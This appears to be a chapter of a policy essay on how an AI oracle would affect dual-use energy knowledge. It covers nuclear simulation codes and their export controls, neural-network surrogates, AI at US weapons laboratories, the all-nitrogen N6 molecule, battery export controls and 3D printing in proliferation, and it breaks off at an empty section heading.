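Experiments settled the hafnium dispute, but they would be too slow, expensive or dangerous for most questions in nuclear engineering. Engineers instead use simulation codes, programs that calculate how a reactor, a shield or a warhead would behave. Such a code is already an oracle in a narrow sense, since it takes a description of a design and returns numbers. The US government has long restricted who may use the most sensitive codes. Developers are now training neural networks on the output of simulation codes, and it is less clear how the restrictions apply to those networks.

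### Following neutrons through a reactor

Engineers use simulation codes to calculate how much power each part of a reactor core will produce and how much radiation will get through the concrete around it. Physicists know the equations for how neutrons move, but nobody can solve them on paper for a core with thousands of fuel rods. A Monte Carlo code instead follows one simulated neutron at a time and uses random numbers to determine what happens to it.

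The engineer enters the shape and materials of the core. The code also needs nuclear data, which give the probability that a neutron of a certain energy will bounce off each kind of nucleus, be absorbed by it or split it. The code starts a neutron in the fuel and picks a random direction. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and moves the neutron a distance of −L × ln(r), where L is the average distance neutrons travel between collisions in that material. Another random number determines what the collision does. If the neutron splits a nucleus, the code releases new neutrons and follows them later.

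After millions of these histories, the code adds up where the fissions happened to map the power, and counts how many neutrons reached the far side of the concrete. Both results are statistical estimates, and halving the error takes four times as many neutrons. Shielding is harder to calculate because so few neutrons get through. If one in a million does, an estimate accurate to 1 percent requires about 10,000 of them, and so about 10 billion histories. Programmers have ways to concentrate the calculation on the neutrons that affect the result, but a detailed calculation can still occupy many processors for hours or days.

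### MCNP and OpenMC

The best-known code of this kind is MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle), which Los Alamos assembled from several of its own programs in 1977 and released for wider distribution in 1983. Valentine (2023) counted more than 23,000 copies distributed since 2010, about half to US universities and government-sponsored organisations and more than 27 percent to organisations abroad.

OpenMC does similar work to MCNP. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing it in 2011 and now do so with Argonne and outside contributors. Anyone in any country can download the complete program without giving a name. MCNP tracks more kinds of particle and has a much longer record of comparison with experiments, but an engineer could use either for many reactor calculations.

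Getting MCNP takes longer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* tells students that a well-prepared request typically takes two weeks. RSICC, the software centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that distributes the code, normally supplies only US persons and citizens of approved countries. Applicants must explain in the first person what they will use the code for, and must declare any use involving fuel-cycle plants, ships or spacecraft. Each licence covers one person, one employer and one version, and even a computer administrator who could open the files needs a licence. Foreigners who want the source code need approval from NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads.

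These restrictions come from Part 810 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. According to the Federal Register's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the rule controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance across most of the fuel cycle, including enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing. Companies may do much ordinary reactor business with approved countries under a general authorization, which they do not have to request. For other countries, they need specific permission from the Secretary of Energy. CustomsMobile's *Activities requiring specific authorization*, a copy of the rule from February 2026, shows that sharing sensitive nuclear technology requires that permission for every country.

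The rule also has large exemptions. The Department of Energy lists publicly available information and technology, the results of fundamental research (work whose results scientists ordinarily publish), and fusion reactors themselves. OpenMC appears to be exempt as public technology, even though it simulates the same neutron behavior as a program the rule controls.

The government therefore controls this software mainly by its origin. A rule based on physics would have to cover OpenMC, codes from other countries and many textbooks. It would be hard to enforce and would hamper reactor safety work everywhere. Controlling by origin is easier, but it protects only what is specific to the controlled program, mainly its extra features, testing and developer support. It also gives the government a record of who uses the program and for what, which no one has for OpenMC.

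Officials have changed their minds about what to restrict. In November 2001 an export control office ordered the MCNP manual removed from public websites, as Los Alamos National Laboratory noted at the time, but the laboratory now offers a current manual on its own site. In February 2023 the Department of Energy brought SCALE, Oak Ridge's suite of reactor codes, under Part 810. The tighter rule can limit new copies of SCALE, but it does little to control what earlier users learned.

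An AI model that could write software would further weaken controls based on a code's origin, because it could produce a neutron code that no laboratory owned. This would change little for reactor work as long as OpenMC is free. Users would still have to check whether the new program's results were correct, which for weapons is harder than writing the program.

### How simulation replaced nuclear tests

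Until 1992, US weapons designers got their most important evidence from nuclear explosions. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropologist's study of Los Alamos, describes a cycle in which teams designed a device, built it and exploded it under the Nevada desert. Late in the Cold War, a test could take up to five years to prepare. The laboratories seldom repeated a test often enough to calculate a weapon's failure rate. They gained confidence by trying new designs and checking their predictions against the results. The tests also trained new designers, and many people feared that these skills would fade when testing stopped.

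Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in autumn 1992. In 1995 the Department of Energy formally adopted science-based stockpile stewardship as a replacement for testing. Staff take weapons apart to look for ageing, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and use computer simulations to judge whether any change matters. They also regularly consult the records of past tests. The laboratories must still certify every year that the weapons would work.

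Designers now have to simulate weapons older than any they tested. McNamara writes that during the Cold War the laboratories expected to replace a weapon after 15 to 20 years, and the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years. After 1992 the same weapons stayed in service, so designers had to predict effects of ageing they had no experience with.

The test records matter more than the equations in the codes. Much of the underlying physics is in textbooks, but a program has to simplify it, and each simplification introduces an error of unknown size. These errors can cancel out in one case and add up in another. Programmers can check that a code solves its equations correctly without running experiments, but they need measurements for validation, which is checking whether the equations describe the real world. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes experiments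 that draw on old underground test data and generate new data to validate the codes used to certify weapons.

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and keeps most of the detailed results secret. A state without such records could write a weapons code, or ask an AI model for one, but would have much less data to check it against. It would have to trust the AI model's calculations for a device it had never tested, a risk some states might accept for a simple design. An established nuclear power could check the AI model's code against its own test records, so it would gain more from the same answer.

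### Training a network to imitate a code

A surrogate model is a neural network trained to reproduce the results of a slower simulation. For the reactor above, an engineer might build one in four steps:

1. Choose the inputs that will vary, such as fuel enrichment, control-rod position and coolant temperature, and set a range for each.
2. Run the full code for thousands of combinations within those ranges, recording the power map and the radiation outside the shield.
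3. Train a network on most of the runs, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its predictions match the code's results.
4. Test it on the runs held back from training, then use it in place of the code.

Suppose, for illustration, that each full run takes two hours and the engineer needs 5,000 runs to train the network, for a total of 10,000 hours of computing. If the trained network then takes a thousandth of a second to evaluate a design, the engineer can compare a million designs in about 17 minutes. The original code would need about 228 years on the same machine. A surrogate is therefore well worth training to search through many designs, but not to evaluate a few.

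Fusion researchers have reported speed-ups of this order. In 2025 a team from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Oak Ridge described HEAT-ML, a neural network that calculates which surfaces inside a tokamak lie in the shadow of others and so escape the worst heat. The team trained it on about 1,000 simulations of SPARC, Commonwealth's demonstration machine. The network takes a few milliseconds to do a calculation that took the original code about 30 minutes, which makes it several hundred thousand times faster. It covers only one small part of SPARC and would need new training for a different machine.

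An earlier surrogate, published in 2024 by a team led from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, forecasts how the plasma in a tokamak moves. It ran about a million times faster than the simulation it imitated. Its mean squared error against the simulation was about 0.00001 on data rescaled to a common range, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.003 on that scale. If the simulation is wrong about a real plasma, the surrogate's forecasts will include that error as well as the surrogate's own.

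### What the weights contain

The weights of a surrogate store, in compressed form, how the chosen outputs depend on the chosen inputs. They do not contain the code's equations or source text in readable form. Someone who obtained the reactor surrogate could learn how that type of core behaves, but could not use it to simulate a different kind of machine.

A surrogate may be badly wrong outside its training range. One trained on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent would still return a power map for HALEU at 19.75 percent, with nothing to show that the answer was an extrapolation. A Monte Carlo code can track neutrons through fuel it has never simulated if it has suitable nuclear data. Developers can train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, or run unusual cases through the full simulation code. Neither precaution is certain to catch an error; networks trained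 on the same runs, for example, can be wrong in the same way.

The narrow range also limits the weapons risk. A surrogate trained on civilian power reactors contains very little information about anything else, even if the program that generated its training runs is sensitive. A network trained on weapons simulations or old test results poses a greater risk, because its weights could contain some of the valuable information in that data, and a user might recover it with enough queries. The weights would also fit on a small drive. Officials should therefore classify a surrogate mainly by its training data and give much less weight to the name of the program that generated the data.

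Larger models are harder to assess from their training data alone. A network trained on many codes, for many kinds of machine, would have fewer obvious gaps, and its developers might not know everything it could predict. They would have to review the data before training and test the model's abilities afterward.

### Whether export rules reach the weights

Part 810 applies to technical data in many forms, including models, formulae and engineering designs stored on computing devices. A company that built a surrogate for its own reactor and sent the weights abroad would probably need the same authorization as if it had sent drawings of the core. If university researchers trained a surrogate on OpenMC runs and published it, the exemptions for public technology and fundamental research would probably apply.

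It is less clear how the restrictions apply to a surrogate trained on MCNP runs. RSICC's conditions restrict the program and its manuals, but scientists routinely publish results calculated with it. A single result reveals almost nothing about the program, but a network trained on 100,000 results could replace it for one type of problem, and the network's users would not need to apply for a licence. The government could close this gap by adding conditions on model training to the MCNP licence, at least for fuel-cycle plants and the other uses it already asks applicants to declare.

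The US government has also tried applying general export rules to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government's concern was cybersecurity. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported the end of the ban on 1 July.

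Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order had a weak legal basis. Under the Commerce rules, a company that releases technology to a foreigner inside the country has exported it. Handing over a model's weights probably counts as a release, but letting someone send the model questions over the internet probably does not, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The government might reply that users can train their own model on enough of the answers, a method called distillation. The essay calls this reply unpersuasive because the same rules let companies share finished software that a determined programmer could reverse-engineer. It adds that the Commerce list has no category for model weights, because in May 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have created one.

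Engineers make a surrogate essentially by distillation, except that they query a physics code instead of an AI model. The nuclear rules are stricter about this, though only indirectly. RSICC sometimes lets people from countries that are not on the approved list use MCNP on a secure server, but it decides each case individually, so even users who see only the results need permission.

Part 810 could even apply to an oracle's answers, because it defines assistance to include instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting services. On a plain reading, a US company whose oracle helped a foreign engineer design a reprocessing plant would be providing assistance, even if it had released no software. The exemption for public information would cover an answer drawn from published papers, but probably not a new method that the oracle had worked out. Regulators wrote the definition with human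 consultants in mind, who know their clients, but a company may not know who is using its oracle.

An oracle's operator could copy part of RSICC's system by requiring users to give their names, state their purpose and declare any work on enrichment or reprocessing. Users could lie, as MCNP applicants can, but investigators could compare their statements with the questions they later asked.

### AI companies and the weapons laboratories

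US weapons laboratories have begun using commercial AI alongside their own codes. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for staff at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia). OpenAI said the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. In July 2025 Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 staff. This was separate from Anthropic's work with NNSA on a filter for nuclear questions.

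Language models can help staff search old reports, write programs and suggest experiments. They also produce wrong answers that sound confident, and a laboratory that certifies warheads has few ways to discover such a mistake without a nuclear test. Staff can control this risk by using the models to propose ideas and validated codes to check those ideas. The risk grows if staff skip the check to meet tight schedules, and GAO reports that NNSA officials describe the present workload as the heaviest in three decades.

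Laboratories that depend on an online model also risk losing access to it. The June order showed that the government could make a leading model unavailable to all its users within days, for reasons unrelated to their work. A copy on a laboratory's own computers is safer from interruption, but the laboratory must then guard the model's weights. If staff trained the model further on secret documents, the weights would need the same protection as the documents.

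The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, makes these efforts part of a much larger programme led by the Department of Energy. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. The department is connecting its scientific data, computers and research facilities with those of NNSA. In July, Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, described it as a $5 billion programme in which Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

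By October the Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first-year group. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports that 12 of them shared $159 million. Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads one of the 12, which will build a digital twin of SPARC to simulate and improve its operation. Other awards went to work on geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth separation and enzymes, so much of the programme has no link to weapons.

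In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its teams designed with AI and took to flight testing quickly and at lower cost. In July, NNSA (2026) presented plans for two Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with NVIDIA hardware. Mission is for classified weapons work and Vision is for open research. Keeping the machines separate is sensible, but methods that researchers develop on one can still help users of the other.

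Lawmakers have asked about the dangers of AI agents acting without limits, and about adversaries reverse-engineering the Genesis models, according to FedScoop. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, promised strong protection but said that success would depend on the country's ability to "run faster". The lawmakers' second concern again involves the security of model weights. A model trained on data from both civilian and weapons laboratories would be a more valuable target than either collection alone, and a thief could use it without understanding the files. Separate models for open and secret data would reduce the loss from any one theft, but they would find fewer of the connections the programme is meant to find.

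Scientists have also worried about money. Zhang records that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. GAO found a related weakness at NNSA, which in 2024 set priorities for 46 investments in research facilities but did not fully assess the staff, equipment and materials those investments would need. AI increases the need for all three, because faster models produce more predictions to check by experiment.

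## Energetic materials and batteries: the all-nitrogen molecule of 2025

Explosives chemists and battery engineers both try to store more energy in less weight. A request for better energy storage is usually not a request for a better bomb, though it can sound like one. How much energy a material stores and how fast it releases that energy are separate properties, and an explosive depends mainly on speed.

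### Petrol, TNT and a battery

Petrol holds 46.9 megajoules per kilogram, according to Timmes's Arizona State University lecture *Specific Energy Densities*. Goshen College's *What is energy?* reproduces a table by the physicist Richard Muller with values equivalent to about 2.7 megajoules per kilogram for TNT and 21 for chocolate chip cookies. A very good lithium-ion cell stores about 300 watt-hours per kilogram, or 1.08 megajoules.

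| Material | Megajoules per kilogram | What it reacts with |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 46.9 | Oxygen from the air |
| Chocolate chip cookies | About 21 | Oxygen from the air |
| TNT | About 2.7 | Nothing from outside |
| Lithium-ion cell | About 1.1 | Nothing from outside |

The comparison favours petrol because it leaves out the weight of the air. An engine needs about 15 kilograms of air to burn one kilogram of petrol, and the mixture contains only about 3 megajoules per kilogram, close to the figure for TNT.

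TNT carries its own oxygen in the same molecule as its fuel, so a shock wave can set off the whole charge almost at once, whereas petrol in a tank burns only where its vapour meets the air. Sandia National Laboratories (2020) notes in its definition of energetic materials that they usually contain a fuel and an oxidiser, which supplies oxygen or does the same job.

A battery also contains everything it needs to react, but it keeps the reactants in two separate electrodes. The reaction can proceed only as fast as electrons flow through the external circuit. A drone that drains a kilogram of good cells in ten minutes draws about 1.8 kilowatts, as much as a kettle. Even if a kilogram of TNT took a ten-thousandth of a second to react, its power would be 27 gigawatts, roughly the output of 27 large nuclear reactors.

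Batteries can still be dangerous. A damaged cell may overheat and ignite its neighbours, and the gases it gives off can explode in a closed room. But battery engineers spend much of their time preventing such failures, while explosives chemists want a fast reaction.

### The six-nitrogen molecule

Most of the air is nitrogen, whose atoms are joined in pairs by one of the strongest bonds in chemistry. Materials whose nitrogen atoms are bonded more weakly release energy when the atoms regroup into pairs. Chemists had made such materials before, but Carnegie Science notes that the methods were too extreme for mass production.

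In June 2025, Weiyu Qian, Artur Mardyukov and Peter Schreiner of the University of Giessen in Germany reported in *Nature* that they had made hexanitrogen (N₆), a neutral molecule of six nitrogen atoms. Until then, the only neutral molecule of pure nitrogen that chemists had isolated was ordinary nitrogen (N₂). The university's announcement, *Chemiker der JLU stellen erstmals Hexastickstoff her* (2025), gives N₆'s lifetime at room temperature as about 35 milliseconds. The team expects it to last more than a century if kept extremely cold.

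The university's announcement presented the molecule as a possible green energy store because it turns into ordinary nitrogen and releases no carbon dioxide. The announcement also compared the molecule's energy with that of TNT and quoted Schreiner as saying it would be the most efficient energy store.

That claim is too strong, because petrol stores far more energy by weight when there is air to burn it in. A useful energy store also has to be refilled, and nobody has shown a cheap way to put the energy back into ordinary nitrogen. The molecule's main advantages over petrol are that it needs no air and turns quickly into a large volume of gas. Both properties would be useful in rocket fuel and in explosives. Schreiner told Chemistry World that the molecule would be the most useful rocket fuel on the planet, and described its decomposition as "just a burst of energy".

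Other chemists were impressed mainly by the molecule's existence. Karl Christe, a pioneer of the field, thought the work deserved a Nobel prize, but he also pointed out that only small energy barriers keep the molecule from falling apart and that it would release a huge amount of energy if it did. That combination is a drawback in an energy store that people have to transport and keep for months. Christopher Cummins of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed that people looking for high-energy materials always ask about nitrogen content, which here is 100 percent. Philipp Wagner of the University of Tübingen said it was not yet clear whether the molecule would have any applications.

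The label "energy storage" is common in this field. The University of Bayreuth's 2024 press release on different compounds, *Nitrogen-based compounds discovered as new high-performance energy storage materials*, says in its first lines that such materials are of great interest for space research and defence. The compounds do store energy, so the label isn't dishonest, but a reader who saw only the headline would probably think of batteries.

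By 2026 Schreiner was more careful, saying in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Chemical Energy Storage*, an interview for a science prize, that the discovery was not yet an energy-storage technology and that chemists still had to learn whether they could release the energy safely and controllably. Until they know they can, the molecule resembles an explosive more than a battery.

The discovery makes no difference to a small group, because ordinary explosives are far easier to obtain than a substance that decomposes in a fraction of a second. It is also no use to an army, which would need an explosive that survives years in storage. A state's research laboratory might gain more, because it now knows that such a molecule can exist. Schreiner expects the general approach to yield many more all-nitrogen molecules, and he is trying to make one with ten atoms. The discovery is a mild idea hazard,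 in Bostrom's sense, but governments learned little from it because military laboratories had studied all-nitrogen compounds for decades. Christe made a charged five-atom version at a US Air Force laboratory in 1999.

### What machine learning can predict

Chemists have long had more ideas for energetic molecules than they could safely test, and machine learning helps them choose among them. Developers train a model on the structures and measured or calculated properties of known compounds. The model then estimates the same properties for molecules that nobody has made, far faster than a detailed quantum-mechanical calculation would.

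The method has less training data here than in drug discovery. For each measurement, a chemist must make and test a hazardous substance, and governments keep many of the results secret. Some properties are also hard to measure consistently. Whether an impact sets off a sample, for example, depends on the crystals and the test equipment as well as the molecule. Researchers can add calculated data, but the model then has the same weaknesses as a surrogate of a reactor code, and the new kinds of molecule of most interest lie outside the range of its training data.

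Most of the work comes after a correct prediction. Chemists have to find a way to make the substance affordably and show that it doesn't degrade in storage, react with its container or go off when dropped. These demands often conflict, because molecules that release more energy tend to be easier to set off by accident. A US Navy laboratory first made one powerful explosive in 1987, but almost forty years later American forces still use it sparingly, partly because it is expensive.

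A better model would therefore shorten the search more than the development. A superintelligent oracle might go further than current models by also working out how to make the molecule and predicting its faults. A state or an arms company would then need less design knowledge of its own, though someone would still have to carry out the dangerous tests.

The same predictions have a large civilian use. Companies that make medicines and dyes sometimes create unstable compounds by accident, and a warning before they scale up the reaction can save lives. A model that can identify dangerous molecules could also help someone look for them. Its operator could reduce that risk by letting users ask about a compound they already work with but refusing to rank new ones by explosive power.

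### What researchers and funders publish

Academic chemists in this field mostly publish openly. The Giessen team described its work in *Nature*, and the American Chemical Society's magazine then chose N₆ as its molecule of the year. In the university's statement on the award, *Hexastickstoff zum „Molekül des Jahres 2025“ gewählt* (Justus-Liebig-Universität Gießen, 2025), Schreiner warned about accidents, saying that the energy must never be released all at once. Neither of the university's two statements discusses misuse.

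American funders work under a 1985 presidential directive that leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted wherever possible and relies on classification for anything that needs protection. Defence laboratories review their own reports before release and mark each one for the public or for a narrower audience. The US munitions list controls many military explosives and technical data about them, but exempts information that is already public.

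This arrangement is reasonable for papers about molecules that last milliseconds, because such research is very far from producing a weapon. It fits trained models less well, because officials wrote the rules for documents, and a reviewer who can judge one report cannot easily judge everything a model might predict. As with surrogates of nuclear codes, the training data are the best guide to what a model could reveal.

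### Batteries in drones and submarines

Military batteries share a little chemistry with explosives. Many missiles contain a single-use thermal battery, in which a small pyrotechnic charge melts a salt so that current can flow. *Wanted*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that these have little in common with the rechargeable batteries in a fighter jet. Most battery research concerns rechargeable cells, which need reactions that run smoothly in both directions thousands of times. Knowing how to achieve that is of little help in designing an explosive.

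Better batteries have military value because they can power equipment such as small drones. These drones need light cells, and the battery limits how far they can fly and how much they can lift, including explosives. RUSI cites an estimate that drones may have caused as much as 70 percent of frontline casualties in Ukraine, which planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025.

Bazilian, Gilbert and Mistry (2026) distinguish several military needs for batteries in *Establishing Battery Supply Chain Resilience for Drones*. A reconnaissance drone that returns uses its battery like fuel and has to recharge it many times. A one-way attack drone uses up its battery along with the weapon, so buyers want high power at a low price. Munitions that sit in storage need batteries that still work years later. No single improvement serves all of these needs equally, since a cell that lasts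 for ten thousand charges, for example, has no added benefit in a drone that flies once.

A conventional submarine runs on batteries while submerged, and until recently nearly all navies used lead-acid ones. Naval Today's *TotalEnergies’ subsidiary to supply Li-ion battery systems for Barracuda and Scorpene submarines* (2026) reported in July that the French company Saft would supply lithium-ion systems, which store more energy by weight than lead-acid batteries and let the boats stay submerged for longer.

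Batteries also have limits that explosives research would not remove. War on the Rocks notes that batteries store much less energy than the same weight of petrol, which restricts what battery-powered aircraft can do. Larger military drones will probably keep burning fuel for some time.

Armed forces depend on a battery industry built mainly for other customers. Bazilian and colleagues cite an estimate that defence used 4.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, less than 0.3 percent of the roughly 1,600 used worldwide. Drones accounted for 39 percent of defence use. To keep a better battery from armies, a government would have to keep it from carmakers too, or control who buys the few products that armies need most.

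### China's battery export controls

China has tried to control batteries in roughly that way. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry and customs administration issued *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第58号* (2025), known in English as Announcement No. 58. From 8 November, exporters would have needed a licence for lithium-ion cells and packs that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram. The announcement also covered technology for making such cells, various production machines, and materials for both electrodes. The stated reasons were national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation.

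The 300 watt-hour threshold makes some military sense. Laha, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Batteries*, explain that drone batteries need to be particularly light, while grid storage mainly needs large capacity. A limit on energy per unit of weight therefore covers cells useful in aircraft and exempts most of those used in grid storage. But the list also included materials for lithium iron phosphate batteries, a relatively heavy type common in cars and stationary storage. Protecting an industrial lead explains their inclusion better than security does, since Chinese companies hold more than 65 percent of the world battery market.

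The licensing rules have not taken effect. On 7 November 2025, a day before they were due to start, the ministry and the customs administration suspended them until 10 November 2026, after a summit between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Shortly before the suspension expired, China extended it to 10 January 2027 while trade talks continued, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). 金融界's *11月12日锂电行业信息汇总* (2026), a market summary from a Chinese financial news site, confirms that the extension covers the battery rules.

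Other restrictions continue. In July 2025 China added several battery-manufacturing technologies to a separate list of restricted exports, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported in late November that a ban on dual-use exports to American military users also remained in force.

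Beijing had already targeted a single company in 2024. After Washington approved a sale of attack drones to Taiwan, China blocked battery sales to the American drone maker Skydio, which had no other supplier, according to The Information's *Startups Gravitate to a New, Pentagon-backed Battery to Bypass China’s Chokehold*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Battery Statecraft* describes the October rules as a way to turn China's market position against foreign defence suppliers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judges more generally that China has used export controls to retaliate and coerce since 2020.

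A government that can suspend a security measure for a trade deal probably values it partly as a bargaining chip, so a battery's inclusion on an export control list is poor evidence of how dangerous battery knowledge is. The military concern may still be real, because states also trade away real security interests.

The controls also depend on China's lead in manufacturing. If an oracle told everyone how to make a light, cheap cell from common materials, China would lose much of its leverage, and more countries could build drones without needing anyone's permission. Both effects would take years, because a company with the recipe still needs factories and trained staff.

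### Storage questions an oracle could answer

An oracle could freely answer most questions about storing energy, because the answers wouldn't bring anyone closer to an explosive. Companies want cells that last longer, resist fire, charge in cold weather, use cheaper metals and are easy to take apart for recycling. Grid storage is an especially easy case because weight hardly matters.

Lighter batteries need a little more thought because they would improve drones and submarines. They would cause ordinary military harm, spread across every country with an electronics industry, but their benefits to transport would be large. It would make sense to answer the question of how to make them, perhaps after giving governments time to prepare for longer-range drones. Thousands of companies are already looking for the answer, so withholding it would have little lasting effect.

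Requests for more power are easy to misread. Electric cars and surgeons' cordless drills both need batteries that discharge fast, but a circuit controls the current and the user can switch it off. An operator should worry when someone asks for a substance that reacts without air, needs no circuit and releases all its energy at once, because that is an explosive or a propellant, even if the requester calls it storage.

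One way to tell whether someone wants a material for energy storage is to ask whether a slower release would do. A power company would accept, and usually prefer, a material that took an hour to deliver its energy. Someone who rejects every slow option has a different purpose. Rocket companies are an exception because they have legitimate reasons to want a fast release of energy and a lot of gas. Governments already license many of them, so an operator could limit detailed propellant work to licensed companies.

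The oracle could first estimate whether any all-nitrogen compound might compete economically with batteries or synthetic fuels, counting the energy needed to make it and keep it cold. It could do this without naming a molecule. If none could compete, the climate argument for searching further would disappear. If one might, the next question would be how to release its energy slowly and controllably, and an answer could still be useful to a weapons laboratory that wanted a powerful explosive it could store safely.

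## 3D printing, solar cells and superconductors: requests with no nuclear purpose

An oracle's operator could try to avoid most of these problems by refusing every question about reactors, isotopes, fusion capsules and explosives. The oracle could still help with solar panels, power lines and factories, which cover much of what an energy ministry wants to know. But it would also still answer questions about the machines, metals and workshops that a weapons programme needs, because those questions have no nuclear content. Industrial 3D printing is a well-documented test case, because experts have argued since 2015 about whether this general manufacturing tool could help a state build a bomb.

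### The warning of 2015

3D printing, known in industry as additive manufacturing, builds an object by laying down thin layers of material according to a digital build file. Most older machine tools cut the object out of a larger block. Printers waste less material and can make shapes that cutting tools cannot. Engineers have used them for prototypes since the 1980s, and by 2015 aerospace companies were printing metal parts for jet engines and rockets.

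Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, warned that 3D printing would make nuclear weapons easier to acquire and harder to detect. They compared building a bomb to solving a jigsaw puzzle in which getting the pieces is one of the hardest parts. A state that tries to buy centrifuge components abroad may alert foreign governments to its programme. They argued that, with a printer and the right build files, the state could make many of those components at home, cheaply and with little skill.

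Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret programme has to buy 20 sensitive items abroad, and that each purchase has an independent 5 percent chance of attracting attention. The chance that at least one is noticed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the programme can print 15 of the items and buys only five, the chance falls to about 23 percent. But it also needs to buy a printer and suitable metal powder. If governments watch those sales closely enough to have a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, the overall chance rises to about 50 percent. The amount of warning other governments lose therefore depends heavily on how well they control printers and powders.

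### The sceptics' reply

Nelson (2015) replied a month later, in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, that some of those controls already existed. Exporters needed a licence for the most sensitive metal whether it was powdered or solid. Printed parts also needed a lot of skilled finishing, and engineers struggled to give printed metal the properties of conventional metal. She thought ordinary weapons were the more urgent problem. People had downloaded one group's free files for printable handguns more than 100,000 times before the US government had them taken down.

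Kelley (2017), in *Is Three-dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?*, also argued that a printer can copy a drawing accurately, but the part will have different properties from one that a factory has cast, forged or machined. He concluded that in most cases printing gives no advantage to a small group, or even a state, trying to build a weapon secretly.

Kelley was partly answering speculation that someone might print a complete weapon or centrifuge. Marco Fey, a researcher in Frankfurt, wrote on the PRIF Blog in 2017 that nobody was arguing this, though he still wanted governments to watch the technology. Volpe and Kroenig had claimed only that a state could print many of the components, so showing that a printer cannot make a whole bomb does not refute them. Their weaker claim was that printing needs little skill.

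Brockmann and Kelley (2018), in *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, wrote that 3D printing was already very useful for missile parts. They thought it could help with some centrifuge components and supporting equipment, but that other uses would probably give much worse results than easier methods. They were more worried about build files, which people can email without the authorities noticing.

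Governments can at least punish companies that do this. Siluianov (2024), in *Printers of Mass Destruction*, cites a $27 million penalty against the American printer company 3D Systems, which had emailed drawings of military electronics to its Chinese subsidiary. It is much harder to stop an anonymous person from posting a file online.

No known nuclear programme has depended on printed parts since 2015, so the sceptics have been right so far. Their argument would be weaker if people had access to an oracle. An oracle could not supply the printer or the powder, but it could advise on finishing and write the build file, so nobody would have to steal or email one. Siluianov raises a milder version of this worry, that language models might help people modify design files without leaving traces for regulators, but he gives no example.

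### How printers came under export control

In 2018 almost all modern 3D printers were outside export controls, according to Brockmann and Kelley. Governments did control some of the lasers inside them, some metal powders, and technical data for making other controlled goods. They could also use catch-all rules, which cover unlisted items when the exporter or the government knows that a buyer may use them in a weapons programme. Government experts had discussed 3D printing since 2010 but struggled to agree on new rules. Control lists have to describe machines by measurable features, and technical standards kept changing.

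The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (September 2024) requires a licence to export certain metal 3D printers, and their software and technology, to any country that has not adopted equivalent controls. Officials normally approve exports to close partners and refuse them to countries of concern, such as China. The rule also restricts what companies may share with employees from countries of concern, even inside the United States. The bureau waived that restriction for quantum computing because the industry relies on foreign experts, but said it lacked comparable information about printing.

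The bureau justified the printer controls by citing military aircraft, missiles and propulsion, and did not mention centrifuges. Its reasoning is closer to Nelson's view of the danger than to Volpe and Kroenig's, but the licence requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to make.

Washington also acted without the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that coordinates controls on conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Its members have to agree unanimously, and Russia has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Several European countries wrote their own lists, and the European Union then added the blocked items to its common list through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*. The additions include metal printing systems and associated materials, according to the University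 of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. *Check your material master*, from the trade software company AEB, describes a further update in November 2026.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group can still revise its lists every year. In a May presentation, it described one change from its 2025 meeting, a revision to the entry for a type of gas-cooling machine (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Controls on printers have therefore grown mainly out of concern about conventional weapons, and they depend on governments copying one another's rules. These rules do not bind China, one of the main suppliers of metal printers, because it is not a member of Wassenaar.

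### Five requests for energy and materials

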